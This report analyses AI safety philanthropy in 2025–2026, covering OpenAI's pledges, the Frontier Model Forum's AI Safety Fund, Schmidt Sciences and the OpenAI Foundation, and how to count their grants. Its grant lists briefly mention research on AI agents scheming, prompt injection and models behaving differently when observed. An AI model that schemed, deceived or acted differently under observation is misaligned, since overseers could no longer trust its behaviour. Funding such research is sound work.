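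The reported size of even a small grant programme can depend on whether credits are counted. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 projects on AI's economic and social effects (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* gives the value as $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in credits, so the total could accurately be reported as $1 million or as up to $2 million. Most of the work seems to fall outside catastrophic AI risk.

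### Two pledges that sound like safety grants

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, well over twice what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the commitment covers subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, training and technical support. The first recipients are American water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

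The $1 billion pledge isn't a research grant. "Subsidised" suggests that recipients still pay something, so at least part of the pledge is a discount on OpenAI's products, and some recipients may become ordinary customers when the subsidy ends. The cost to OpenAI could also be far below $1 billion if it measures the discount from its own list prices. The programme may well prevent serious harm, and AI-enabled attacks on a power grid are close to the risks that safety donors worry about. But the pledge would dwarf every other entry in a table of philanthropic spending, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure.

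The second pledge passes most of the tests but fails the one on subject matter. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which has long funded mathematics, committed $15 million in money and resources to help mathematicians evaluate research produced by AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) attributes $5 million of this to OpenAI and gives no separate amounts for the other two. The foundation will oversee the awards, which makes them more independent of OpenAI than the Fast Grants were. OpenAI still stands to benefit, because its own catalogue held 719 mathematical manuscripts at different stages of review at the time.

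The $15 million belongs outside all three counts, except for any specific award for reducing severe risks from AI. The money is for finding out whether particular proofs are correct and developing standards for reviewing them. Checking AI's work is also a theme of scalable oversight, the area of safety research that studies how to supervise AI on tasks people struggle to judge. The funded work may produce some useful lessons for safety, but so may a lot of other research.

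### Why in-house safety teams don't count

AI companies probably spend more on their own safety staff than on outside grants. An estimate from around the start of 2025 put the cost of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure came from guessing the size of each team, multiplying by typical pay and doubling the result for overheads, so it was rough even then. For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023.

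A company's in-house safety spending should not be added to its outside grants, because it never reaches an outside recipient. The company also directs the in-house work and can use the results in its products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model on their ratings, has both safety and commercial uses. At the launch of the Fast Grants, OpenAI described it as the way to make current systems safe, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. No accountant could say how much of its cost was for safety, and a company that wanted to look generous could count more of its engineers as safety staff.

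In-house research may be just as valuable as outside research. OpenAI argues that companies are in a unique position to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, and that seems right for some kinds of experiment. An estimate of the world's total effort on AI safety should include in-house teams, but they don't add to the money that outside researchers can apply for.

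## Does the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund count?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a trade association for companies that build the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes advice on safety practices and helps its members share information about threats. Since 2025 it has also run the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers. The fund is hard to classify because companies and charitable donors both paid into it without publishing their shares, and because the organisation in charge of it changed in 2025.

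The Forum is a 501(c)(6) business league. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and it doesn't lobby, although the tax rules would allow it to. The Forum's *Membership* adds that a company has to help fund its safety work for at least three years.

The Forum's members also control it. In its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, republished on the nonprofit tax data website Siviq, the Forum explained that each voting member may appoint one director. The Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–25 lists six board members, one each from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

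On its tax return, the Forum classed four of its five voting directors as independent, but the member companies had appointed all four. The form counts a director as independent if, roughly speaking, the organisation doesn't pay them and has no significant dealings with them or their family. The fifth director, Chris Meserole, didn't qualify because the Forum paid him as its executive director.

### Who paid into the fund?

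The fund's eight original donors were the Forum's four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (now listed as Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn. Together they committed over $10 million in October 2023. At the time OpenAI expected more contributions from other partners, but the Forum's later lists have the same eight donors, without Amazon or Meta.

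The annual report describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. The earlier figure was "over $10 million." The original donors may have given more, the fund may have earned interest, or $12 million may be a more exact figure for the same amount.

The only individual donation whose size is public is the $1 million that OpenAI's nonprofit gave in 2024. If OpenAI gave nothing more and the other three companies each gave the same amount, the companies supplied $4 million, or 40% of a $10 million fund. This is a guess, but equal shares would fit how the Forum seems to charge its members. It collected $2 million in dues in its first year, when it had four members for most of the year. Its latest operating revenue, according to the annual report, was $3 million, when it had six members. Both figures work out to $500,000 per company.

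### Where was the money?

The Forum announced the fund but didn't hold the money at first. The fund's administrator was the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that had worked on climate, food systems and public health since 1997. Some of the fund's documents list the administrator as Meridian Prime, so it isn't certain which Meridian entity held the money.

The AI Safety Fund was evidently not in the Forum's accounts. In its tax return for the year to June 2024, the Forum reported $2 million in dues, no contributions and no grants paid, even though the fund's first round of grants began that year. The Forum spent about $1 million, mostly on pay, lawyers, advertising and travel, and ended the year with total assets of $1,005,154.

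Meridian Institute (2025) then announced on 12 May 2025 that it would close by the end of September, citing a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for American nonprofits. (The Forum dates the announcement to June.) Nothing in that account suggests that the AI companies wanted to take over the fund. The fund needed a new administrator quickly because Meridian was closing.

Still, the donors could presumably have looked for another charity. An unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's website says the Forum was chosen for its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to emerging safety priorities. If the copy is accurate, the fund's managers saw closeness to the companies as an advantage. An earlier version of the Forum's page about the fund had instead described it as "administered independently". The current page says the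 Forum manages it directly.

The transfer should appear in a later tax return. The $3 million in the annual report almost certainly excludes the fund, since dues alone would account for it and the second round of grants came to more than $5 million. The Forum awarded that round in November 2025, so the grants belong in its return for the year to June 2026. It signed its first return about seven and a half months after the year ended, and on the same schedule this one would be ready in early 2027.

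### What did the fund pay for?

The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. The fund invited researchers to apply rather than holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It began the round in April 2024 and planned to name the recipients in July, but its update on grantmaking didn't appear until November. The annual report describes the subjects of the research as biosafety tests, ways of dealing with dangerous capabilities, and deceptive behaviour by AI.

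The Forum has since highlighted two first-round projects, without giving the size of either grant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes both:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, some with original photographs and micrographs, test whether a model can help someone fix problems in laboratory work on viruses.
- Nemesys Insights built a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, arranged by the steps that an attacker would have to complete. As of June 2025 it was still awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

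The second round was an open competition. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity, a request for proposals that Meridian issued in November, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Meridian issued a matching call on biosecurity, and the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents followed in December with a limit of $500,000. The last deadline was 31 January 2025, and the Forum announced the results more than ten months later, on 11 December. The fund's administrator closed down during that time.

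The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients from more than 100 proposals:

| Recipient | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Detecting scheming by AI agents from their outward behaviour |
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Institute for Decentralized AI (Cosmos Institute) | Overseeing networks of many agents |
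| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safeguards and their attackers |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | How people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people, probably on industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
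| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents |

According to the annual report, the round totaled more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000 per recipient. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights received money in both rounds.

From the start, the fund supported only research on deployed versions of frontier models, a condition that mattered more than the size of the grants. Grantees could not use the money to look for problems in a model that a company had yet to release. This suited the companies, because grantees could not embarrass them with results about an unreleased product. The condition also has an innocent explanation. Outsiders can't study an unreleased model without its developer's permission, and a fund that relied on such permission would be less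 independent of the companies.

Meridian kept the condition in its calls on cybersecurity and agents but relaxed it for biosecurity. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity also allowed work on applications of frontier models and on specialised biological design tools. The Caltech project may have benefited from this change.

In all three calls, Meridian said the fund was "independent of its funders" and promised that criticism of those funders would not disqualify a proposal. It also required applicants to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. These protections are better than those most company grant programmes advertise, but Meridian no longer runs the fund.

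The two rounds total about $9.2 million. Meserole wrote in the annual report that the Forum had allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. That figure is hard to reconcile with the total unless it includes administration or some other project. If the fund really had $12 million, at most $2.8 million remains, less whatever Meridian charged for running it. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. As of September 2026, the Forum's news page listed no announcements about the fund dated after December 2025.

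The Forum also pays for research outside the fund. In June 2025 it announced a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, to test whether a leading AI model helps novices complete a multi-step biological procedure. A control group would have only the internet. The Forum hasn't published the cost. The Forum's share would belong in the broad count if it was a grant, but not if it was a payment to a contractor for running the study.

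### The five tests, before and after the handover

| Test | Under Meridian | Under the Forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the money come from? | Four AI companies and four other donors | The same |
| What legal body holds it? | A nonprofit outside the AI industry | A trade association |
| Who chooses the recipients? | Meridian, with an advisory committee that included company experts | The Forum, whose board the companies appoint |
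| What does the giver get back? | Help with a public pledge, and tests that anyone suitable can use | The same, plus more say over subjects |
| Is the recipient outside the giver? | Yes | Yes |

Only the second and third answers clearly changed. The Forum would fall in the OECD's business sector because its members appoint the board. Meridian would not have been in that sector, even while it was distributing company money.

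The change in who chooses the grants is a matter of degree. The Frontier Model Forum had planned from the beginning to include experts from AI companies on the fund's advisory committee, alongside outside experts and people with grantmaking experience. It is also unclear how much of the second round the Forum chose. Meridian wrote the calls and received the proposals more than three months before it announced its closure, so its reviewers may have ranked the proposals, or even picked the winners, before the Forum took over. The Forum's announcement mentions "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers. Grants from the remaining money will be clearer evidence of the Forum's own choices, because it will select both the subjects and the recipients.

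The companies get some benefits from the fund. In 2023 they promised the White House that they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. The companies' safety teams can also use tests such as SecureBio's on their own models. But regulators and academic researchers can use SecureBio's test too, and no donor bought a private report. These benefits are incidental to the gift and are not a return of comparable value.

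The fund counts as AI safety philanthropy in the broad sense because its recipients are outsiders working on severe risks and its grants, even after the handover, don't look like purchases. The remaining question is how much of it also belongs in the narrower totals.

### Which count does the money enter?

The simplest rule is to divide each grant according to where the fund's money came from. The companies' share enters only the broad count. The other donors' share enters all three, provisionally including Schmidt's, which would drop out of the narrow count if Schmidt Sciences turned out to be an industry-linked funder. For a fund of exactly $10 million, three possible splits give these results:

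| Companies' share | Narrow count | Middle count | Broad count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% (all four matched OpenAI's $1 million) | $6 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |

The missing split therefore doesn't affect the broad count, but it could change the narrow one sixfold. A charity paid OpenAI's $1 million, so anyone who put the Fast Grants in the middle count because of their legal form should put this payment there too.

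The $10 million is a commitment, but a yearly total should count grants. If every grant had the same mix of company and other money, the fund would add $4 million to the broad count for 2024 and between $0.4 million and $2.4 million to the narrow one. The second round would add $5.2 million to the broad count for 2025 and between about $0.5 million and $3.1 million to the narrow one, although some of that money may not have reached researchers until 2026. To avoid double counting, the amounts that Tallinn, Schmidt and OpenAI's nonprofit paid into the fund should be subtracted from their own totals.

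A stricter rule could be justified after the handover. By 2025, a board of company appointees oversaw the organisation that was spending the money, including what Tallinn had given in 2023. To measure how much research the industry doesn't control, the narrow and middle counts would have to leave out the whole second round, whoever first supplied the money. For a general estimate of giving, dividing by source is fairer, because the charitable donors gave to a fund with an independent administrator and had no obvious way of knowing that it would close.

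Whether to count the fund matters more for describing the new funders than for the field's total. The fund's entire second round was worth a little over 1% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

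## Is Schmidt Sciences an independent funder?

Schmidt Sciences put an undisclosed sum into the AI Safety Fund. That sum stays in the narrow count only if Schmidt Sciences is not industry-linked. No AI company owns it, but Eric Schmidt, who founded it with Wendy Schmidt, ran Google for ten years and reportedly owns about 1% of Anthropic.

### A science funder with a small safety programme

Schmidt Sciences opened in 2024 and grew out of the science work of Schmidt Futures, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's earlier philanthropic venture. It funds astronomy, biology and climate research as well as AI. Its *News and Updates* page lists $45 million for carbon cycle research in October 2025, more than four times the $10 million it announced for AI safety that February.

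Schmidt Sciences is a limited liability company, but according to its *FAQs* it has 501(c)(3) status and is a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The fund is a private foundation, so the 5% spending rule applies to it. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, which summarises the foundation's tax returns, lists assets of $1.59 billion at the end of 2024 and charitable spending of $316 million that year. Five per cent of all those assets is about $79 million, so the foundation spent roughly four times what the rule could have required. The first round of safety grants equalled about 3% of the $316 million.

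The foundation still relies on new gifts, presumably from the Schmidts. It received $255 million in 2024 but only $23 million in 2022. If the gifts stopped, its net assets of $1.44 billion would last about four and a half years at the 2024 rate of spending, ignoring investment returns. A fall in the couple's fortune would therefore threaten the safety programme eventually, but not at once.

### What the safety programme funds

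The 27 projects in the first round received an average of about $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists their subjects, which include whether AI agents stay safe over long periods and how to defend against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. Some projects, such as one on privacy when several AI systems interact, are less closely connected to catastrophic AI risk.

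Schmidt Sciences opened the second round in April 2025 with a call titled *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025). Inference-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, rather than during training. Models that reason this way often write out their steps, and people can use these to check the reasoning if they match what the model is really doing. Several of the 19 projects in this round test whether they do. Another looks for Hawthorne effects, which are changes in a model's behaviour when it is observed.

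Schmidt Sciences offered up to $500,000 per project in the second round, so the 19 projects cost at most $9.5 million. The total was probably lower, since Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a grant of $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan. If that award was typical, the round cost $5.7 million.

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for much larger projects. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million or more, to spend over one to three years. The call had three research aims:

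1. Explain and predict why models that have gone through safety training still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or in long interactions.
2. Develop tests whose results hold up outside the test, and methods that change what a model learns and not only what it says.
3. Find ways to oversee AI when people can't judge its work directly, and deal with risks that arise when AI systems interact.

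Schmidt Sciences wrote that it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger awards. It also offered computing resources and credits for commercial models, which a cash total would leave out.

### How large could the 2026 awards be?

Applications closed on 17 May 2026, and Schmidt Sciences planned to tell applicants its decisions that summer. By mid-November, its news list and home page had listed other AI grants but no awards from the safety call. The call didn't give a total budget either.

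The limits on each award still allow a rough estimate. The first two rounds funded 27 and 19 projects, so suppose the 2026 round funds 23, the midpoint, and that the average project lasts two years. The total then depends mainly on how many of the larger awards Schmidt Sciences makes:

| Assumed awards | Total commitment | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 averaging $400,000 and 3 of $1 million | $11 million | $5.5 million |
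| 15 averaging $600,000 and 8 averaging $2.5 million | $29 million | $14.5 million |
| 8 of $1 million and 15 of $5 million | $83 million | $41.5 million |

The last row is unlikely. The largest sum in any headline on Schmidt Sciences' news list is $47.3 million, which included a partner's money, for turning farm and other organic waste into industrial raw materials. A commitment of $10 million to $50 million, or $5 million to $25 million a year, seems a reasonable guess. The true figure could fall outside this range, because the call set no maximum for the largest awards and Schmidt Sciences could fund far fewer than 23 projects. Since some first payments may not go out until 2027, a yearly total should show this range separately from published awards.

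### Most of its AI grants are not for safety

Eric Schmidt co-chairs a larger Schmidt Sciences programme, AI2050. According to MIT News' *MIT affiliates named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (2025), it asks researchers to imagine that AI has been hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work on the problems people had to solve to get there. Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised up to $12 million to 25 fellows in December 2024. According to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships*, the 28 fellows named in 2025 share more than $18 million over three years.

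Other programmes promote the use of AI in research. Schmidt Sciences funds postdoctoral fellows who apply AI to science, and in December 2025 it awarded $11 million to projects that use AI in the humanities. The Harvard Gazette's *Research team awarded Schmidt Sciences grant for AI humanities project* describes one Harvard team that is building multilingual tools for comparing historical documents from across Eurasia. The team's $600,000 grant is twice the size of Caliskan's.

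The announcements with known amounts, from December 2024 to October 2026, add up as follows:

| Programme | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| AI safety, first round | $10 million |
| AI safety, second round | At most $9.5 million |
| AI2050, fellows named in 2024 and 2025 | $30 million |
| AI in the humanities, 2025 and 2026 | $21 million |
| AI's effect on jobs, 2026 | $3 million |
| Total | At most $73.5 million |

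Counting all of these as AI safety philanthropy would give nearly four times the correct figure. The gap may be larger, because the table leaves out the science fellowships and the 28 AI2050 fellows named in October 2026, but it could shrink once the 2026 safety awards are public.

AI2050 supports some safety research, so leaving it out makes the safety figure slightly too low. A commenter on EA Forum's *Schmidt Futures* page guessed that "very roughly 40%" of a $125 million programme for AI researchers, evidently AI2050, went to AI ethics and safety combined. Forty percent of $30 million would be $12 million, and the part for safety alone would be smaller. The commenter gave no breakdown by project, so a better estimate would require classifying the fellows one by one.

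### Who controls the grants?

Schmidt Sciences meets the test of legal form, because a charity holds the money and no AI company can take it back. Its grants also go to outsiders, and its 2026 call was open to universities, national laboratories and nonprofit research organisations worldwide.

Schmidt Sciences' staff and external reviewers judge the proposals. This is a better arrangement than most AI companies' own grant programmes have, but it is not completely separate from the industry. Granted AI, a grant-search website, describes an advisory board for the safety programme that includes technical staff from OpenAI, alongside people from Open Philanthropy and another safety fund. Schmidt Sciences' announcement of the first round also named Zico Kolter, the OpenAI director, among the grantees. But the same round supported Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for the book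 *AI Snake Oil*, so the reviewers evidently did not avoid critics of the industry.

The Schmidts have more power than any reviewer. The parent foundation's 2024 return lists them as its only directors and Eric Schmidt as its president. They could presumably end the programme or change its subject, even if neither reads the proposals.

### Eric Schmidt's stake in the industry

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and then chaired Google and its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. He stayed on as a technical adviser until 2020, according to WageIndicator's *Eric Schmidt* (2026). These roles have ended, but they are not his only connection to the company.

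Schmidt's investments are current. *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed sources, says he invested tens of millions of dollars in Anthropic in 2021 and owns around 1% of it. *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) recounts that he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, years before the company existed. Schmidt declined to comment on the stake, and it is unclear whether he has sold any of it.

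Before Anthropic went public, estimates valued Schmidt's stake at up to $20 billion, assuming the company would be worth $2 trillion. Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), which would make a 1% stake worth about $13 billion. Any new shares sold in the offering would have diluted the stake slightly. Bloomberg put the rest of Schmidt's fortune at $57.5 billion, so Anthropic may account for nearly a fifth of his wealth.

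Schmidt has also invested in Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs, which all develop AI models. Roddan and Weinberg report in *An Eric Schmidt–Chaired Quantum AI Moon Shot Has a Rocky Launch* that he chaired SandboxAQ, which combines AI with quantum technology, when investors valued it at $5.6 billion.

### Is this ordinary philanthropy?

People who made money in technology have paid for most AI safety work from the start. Two of them, Moskovitz and Tallinn, also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Excluding donors who own part of an AI company would have left very little philanthropy in the field to count.

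The programme is also a poor way to make money. A few hundred thousand dollars for a university laboratory will hardly affect the value of a $13 billion stake, and competitors can use the published results. Schmidt Sciences justifies the grants by arguing that companies have weak incentives to do basic safety research, which is a mild criticism of companies Schmidt has invested in. On this view, some of Schmidt's wealth comes from his investments, but that doesn't change the nature of the grants, and the money belongs in all three counts.

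The opposing argument is that Schmidt has a lot to lose if Anthropic's value falls. A 1% change in its share price changes the value of his reported stake by about $130 million, more than all the AI grants in the table above. This could matter even if he doesn't expect to profit from any particular grant. Research that makes AI safer to sell would suit both the public and Anthropic's shareholders, and the 2026 call combines the two interests by seeking to control risks "while enabling their trustworthy deployment". Research that supported a long pause in AI development might benefit the public at the shareholders' expense. A donor with money at stake could favour the first kind by choosing what the programme is about, without interfering with reviewers' decisions.

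However, the programme's technical focus is weak evidence that Schmidt's AI shares influence its grants. Schmidt Sciences funds scientists in every field it supports, so it would probably pay for experiments rather than political campaigns even if he owned no such shares. His stake gives him an interest but doesn't show that he has acted on it. A donor's current holdings are still a good reason to record the money separately, just as journals ask authors to declare their investments before anyone suspects them of bias. On this view, the grants belong in the middle and broad counts but not the narrow one.

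The rules for the three counts support the second view. A reported stake of about $13 billion is an evident tie to an AI company, so the Schmidts' foundation is excluded from the narrow count. It still qualifies for the middle count, since Anthropic's managers don't run it and Schmidt is an investor in the company, not an executive.

This treats Schmidt more strictly than Tallinn and Moskovitz, who stay in the narrow count despite their own investments in Anthropic. They are included so that the count can be compared with older estimates, not because their money is more independent than Schmidt's.

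For 2025, the choice moves about $10 million to $20 million out of the narrow count, depending on the size of the second round and when Schmidt Sciences paid it. It also removes Schmidt's share of the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences' contributions to the Alignment Project and the call on interacting AI agents should follow the same rule.

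## Is the OpenAI Foundation a philanthropy or a part of OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI and appoints the company's whole board, and nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on that board. By comparison, Eric Schmidt reportedly owns about 1% of Anthropic, a company he does not run. The foundation is also a charity that pays for Alzheimer's research, weather forecasts for farmers and local journalism.

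### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit controlled this arm and had a claim on any profits above the caps. That claim could have ended up worth a great deal or nothing, and the nonprofit couldn't spend it in the meantime. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the latest tax filing.

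In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after outside critics objected and the attorneys general of Delaware and California stepped in. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 had five main parts:

1. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.
2. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Such a company has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.
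3. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. The Foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest.
4. The Foundation received a warrant, which is a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.
5. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. This power comes from special voting rights and not from the size of its stake.

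In return, the nonprofit gave up its right under the caps to most of the gains if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. It now owns about a quarter of the company, whatever the company is worth, plus more if the warrant pays out. But the new stake is much easier to value and sell, so it is better for anyone hoping for a grant this decade.

Delaware and California had a say because their attorneys general supervise charitable assets, and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on these conditions, among others:

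- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require extra precautions or stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
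- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who don't sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation gets access to the company's research, products and employees.
- The company must warn the attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on similar terms and also obtained the company's commitment to stay in the state.

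These conditions do more to promote safety than to separate the Foundation from the company. No other donor in the field can stop an AI company from releasing a model. But the company's directors can still hold all but two of the seats on the Foundation's board. In late summer 2026 the two boards were still almost identical. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sits on both.

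Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins, but in December 2026 EconoTimes still described the Foundation as controlling the company.

### Six figures that are easy to confuse

| Amount | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| $167 billion | The estimated value of the Foundation's interests in OpenAI on 31 December 2025 |
| $25 billion | A commitment to health and AI resilience, with no timetable |
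| At least $1 billion | What the Foundation expected, in March 2026, to invest over the next year |
| $1 billion | Grants it approved in the eight months to early December 2026 |
| Several hundred million dollars | The part of those grants it had paid by then |
| $41 million | Grants it made in 2025 |

The $167 billion consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. If the Foundation still held 26% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, its shares imply a value of about $539 billion for the whole company. The stake is probably worth more now, because investors valued OpenAI more highly during 2026. The rights are much less useful to a grantee than the shares because they depend on the share price over 15 years.

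Neither part is cash, so to pay grants the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow, collect dividends, or get money from the company or another donor. It gave away $41 million in 2025 after starting the year with $14 million, so at least $27 million must have come in. The payments in 2026 needed a much larger source, which the Foundation's tax return for that year should show. If the company gave it cash, the grants would look more like corporate giving than like spending from an endowment.

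An OpenAI stock market listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell its shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) described the next wave of money for the whole field as dependent on AI companies' listings. Anthropic has since listed, but that doesn't make the Foundation's OpenAI shares easier to sell.

The $25 billion covers two programmes, life sciences and AI resilience, and the Foundation hasn't divided it between them. Spending it would take 25 years, until about 2051, at $1 billion a year, or five years at $5 billion a year.

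The $1 billion target, which Almeida (2026) dates to 24 March 2026, was more specific. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the money would go to life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes, so only some of it counts towards the $25 billion. Taylor also wrote that the Foundation "expects to invest" the money, which is weaker than a promise.

The Foundation seems to have met that target early, at least in approvals. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tax filing, says the Foundation approved $1 billion and disbursed several hundred million dollars. The amount disbursed could be less than half the amount approved.

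### Less for AI safety in 2025 than in 2024

According to Almeida, the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024. About $6.3 million of that went to AI safety through the Superalignment grants, the payment to the AI Safety Fund and a grant to the Center for AI Safety. In 2025 its total giving rose more than fivefold, but almost none of it went to AI safety.

The reason is the People-First AI Fund, which OpenAI promised in July 2025 on the advice of a commission it had convened. The $40.5 million round was the fund's first wave and went to community organisations that could spend the money as they liked, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. OpenAI had asked for projects that supported AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity, and few of the groups it chose were dedicated to technology (Associated Press, 2025).

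That leaves about $0.5 million for everything else in 2025. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page on a grant-search website, mentions a 2025 grant to the Center for AI Safety, so some of that money went to safety. The amount is too small to make much difference to a yearly total.

People who follow AI safety funding were unimpressed. In the forum thread *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants* (2025), one person thought the only visible criterion was reaching as many politicians' constituencies as possible, and another, Erich Grunewald, called the list "PR-optimized". They may be right, but a national fund for local groups would probably spread its grants widely anyway. The stronger complaint is that a foundation with a mission about advanced AI gave so little that year to people who study AI's dangers.

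### What the Foundation funded in 2026

The Foundation gave much more in 2026, and to more varied causes. Its first life sciences grants, in April, were for work on Alzheimer's and similar diseases. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced grants in September for datasets that any researcher could use, including one on how the body absorbs drugs. *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes a three-year plan to bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers. The second People-First AI Fund supports 163 American nonprofits, listed in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

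| Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million |
| Public data for health | Over $125 million |
| Alzheimer's and other life sciences, first grants | $100 million |
| Forecasts for farmers | $60 million |
| Community groups, 2026 fund | $50 million |
| Community groups, remainder of the 2025 fund | $9.5 million |
| Total | About $475 million |

Two more awards may belong in the table. On the day of the health data announcement, a cancer centre at the University of North Carolina announced $40 million from the Foundation for data that could improve cancer vaccines, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). This grant seems to be part of the $125 million, so adding it would risk double counting. The Rockefeller Foundation also announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities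 use AI, but each partner's share is unclear.

Depending on how one treats those two awards, about $435 million to $525 million of the approved $1 billion is still unexplained. Some of it is presumably for the Jobs and Economic Futures programme, which the Foundation launched without stating an amount. Some may be for AI resilience grants that the Foundation approved after it gave the $130 million figure. If all of it went to AI resilience, that programme could have approved as much as $655 million, more than Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. This is very unlikely, but the $130 million figure is still not a full-year total or an upper limit.

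### How much of the AI resilience money is for AI safety?

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience programme. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment. He now considers alignment only one part of the problem, so the programme is deliberately broader than most AI safety funders' work. It covers four areas:

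- **Biosecurity:** making dangerous materials harder to get, finding outbreaks early, and developing protective equipment, air cleaning and medicines.
- **Cybersecurity:** protecting important organisations that can't afford to keep up with AI-assisted attacks.
- **Model safety:** independent evaluation, ways to check that companies deploy models safely, and alignment research.
- **Young people:** research on how AI affects children's learning, relationships and development.

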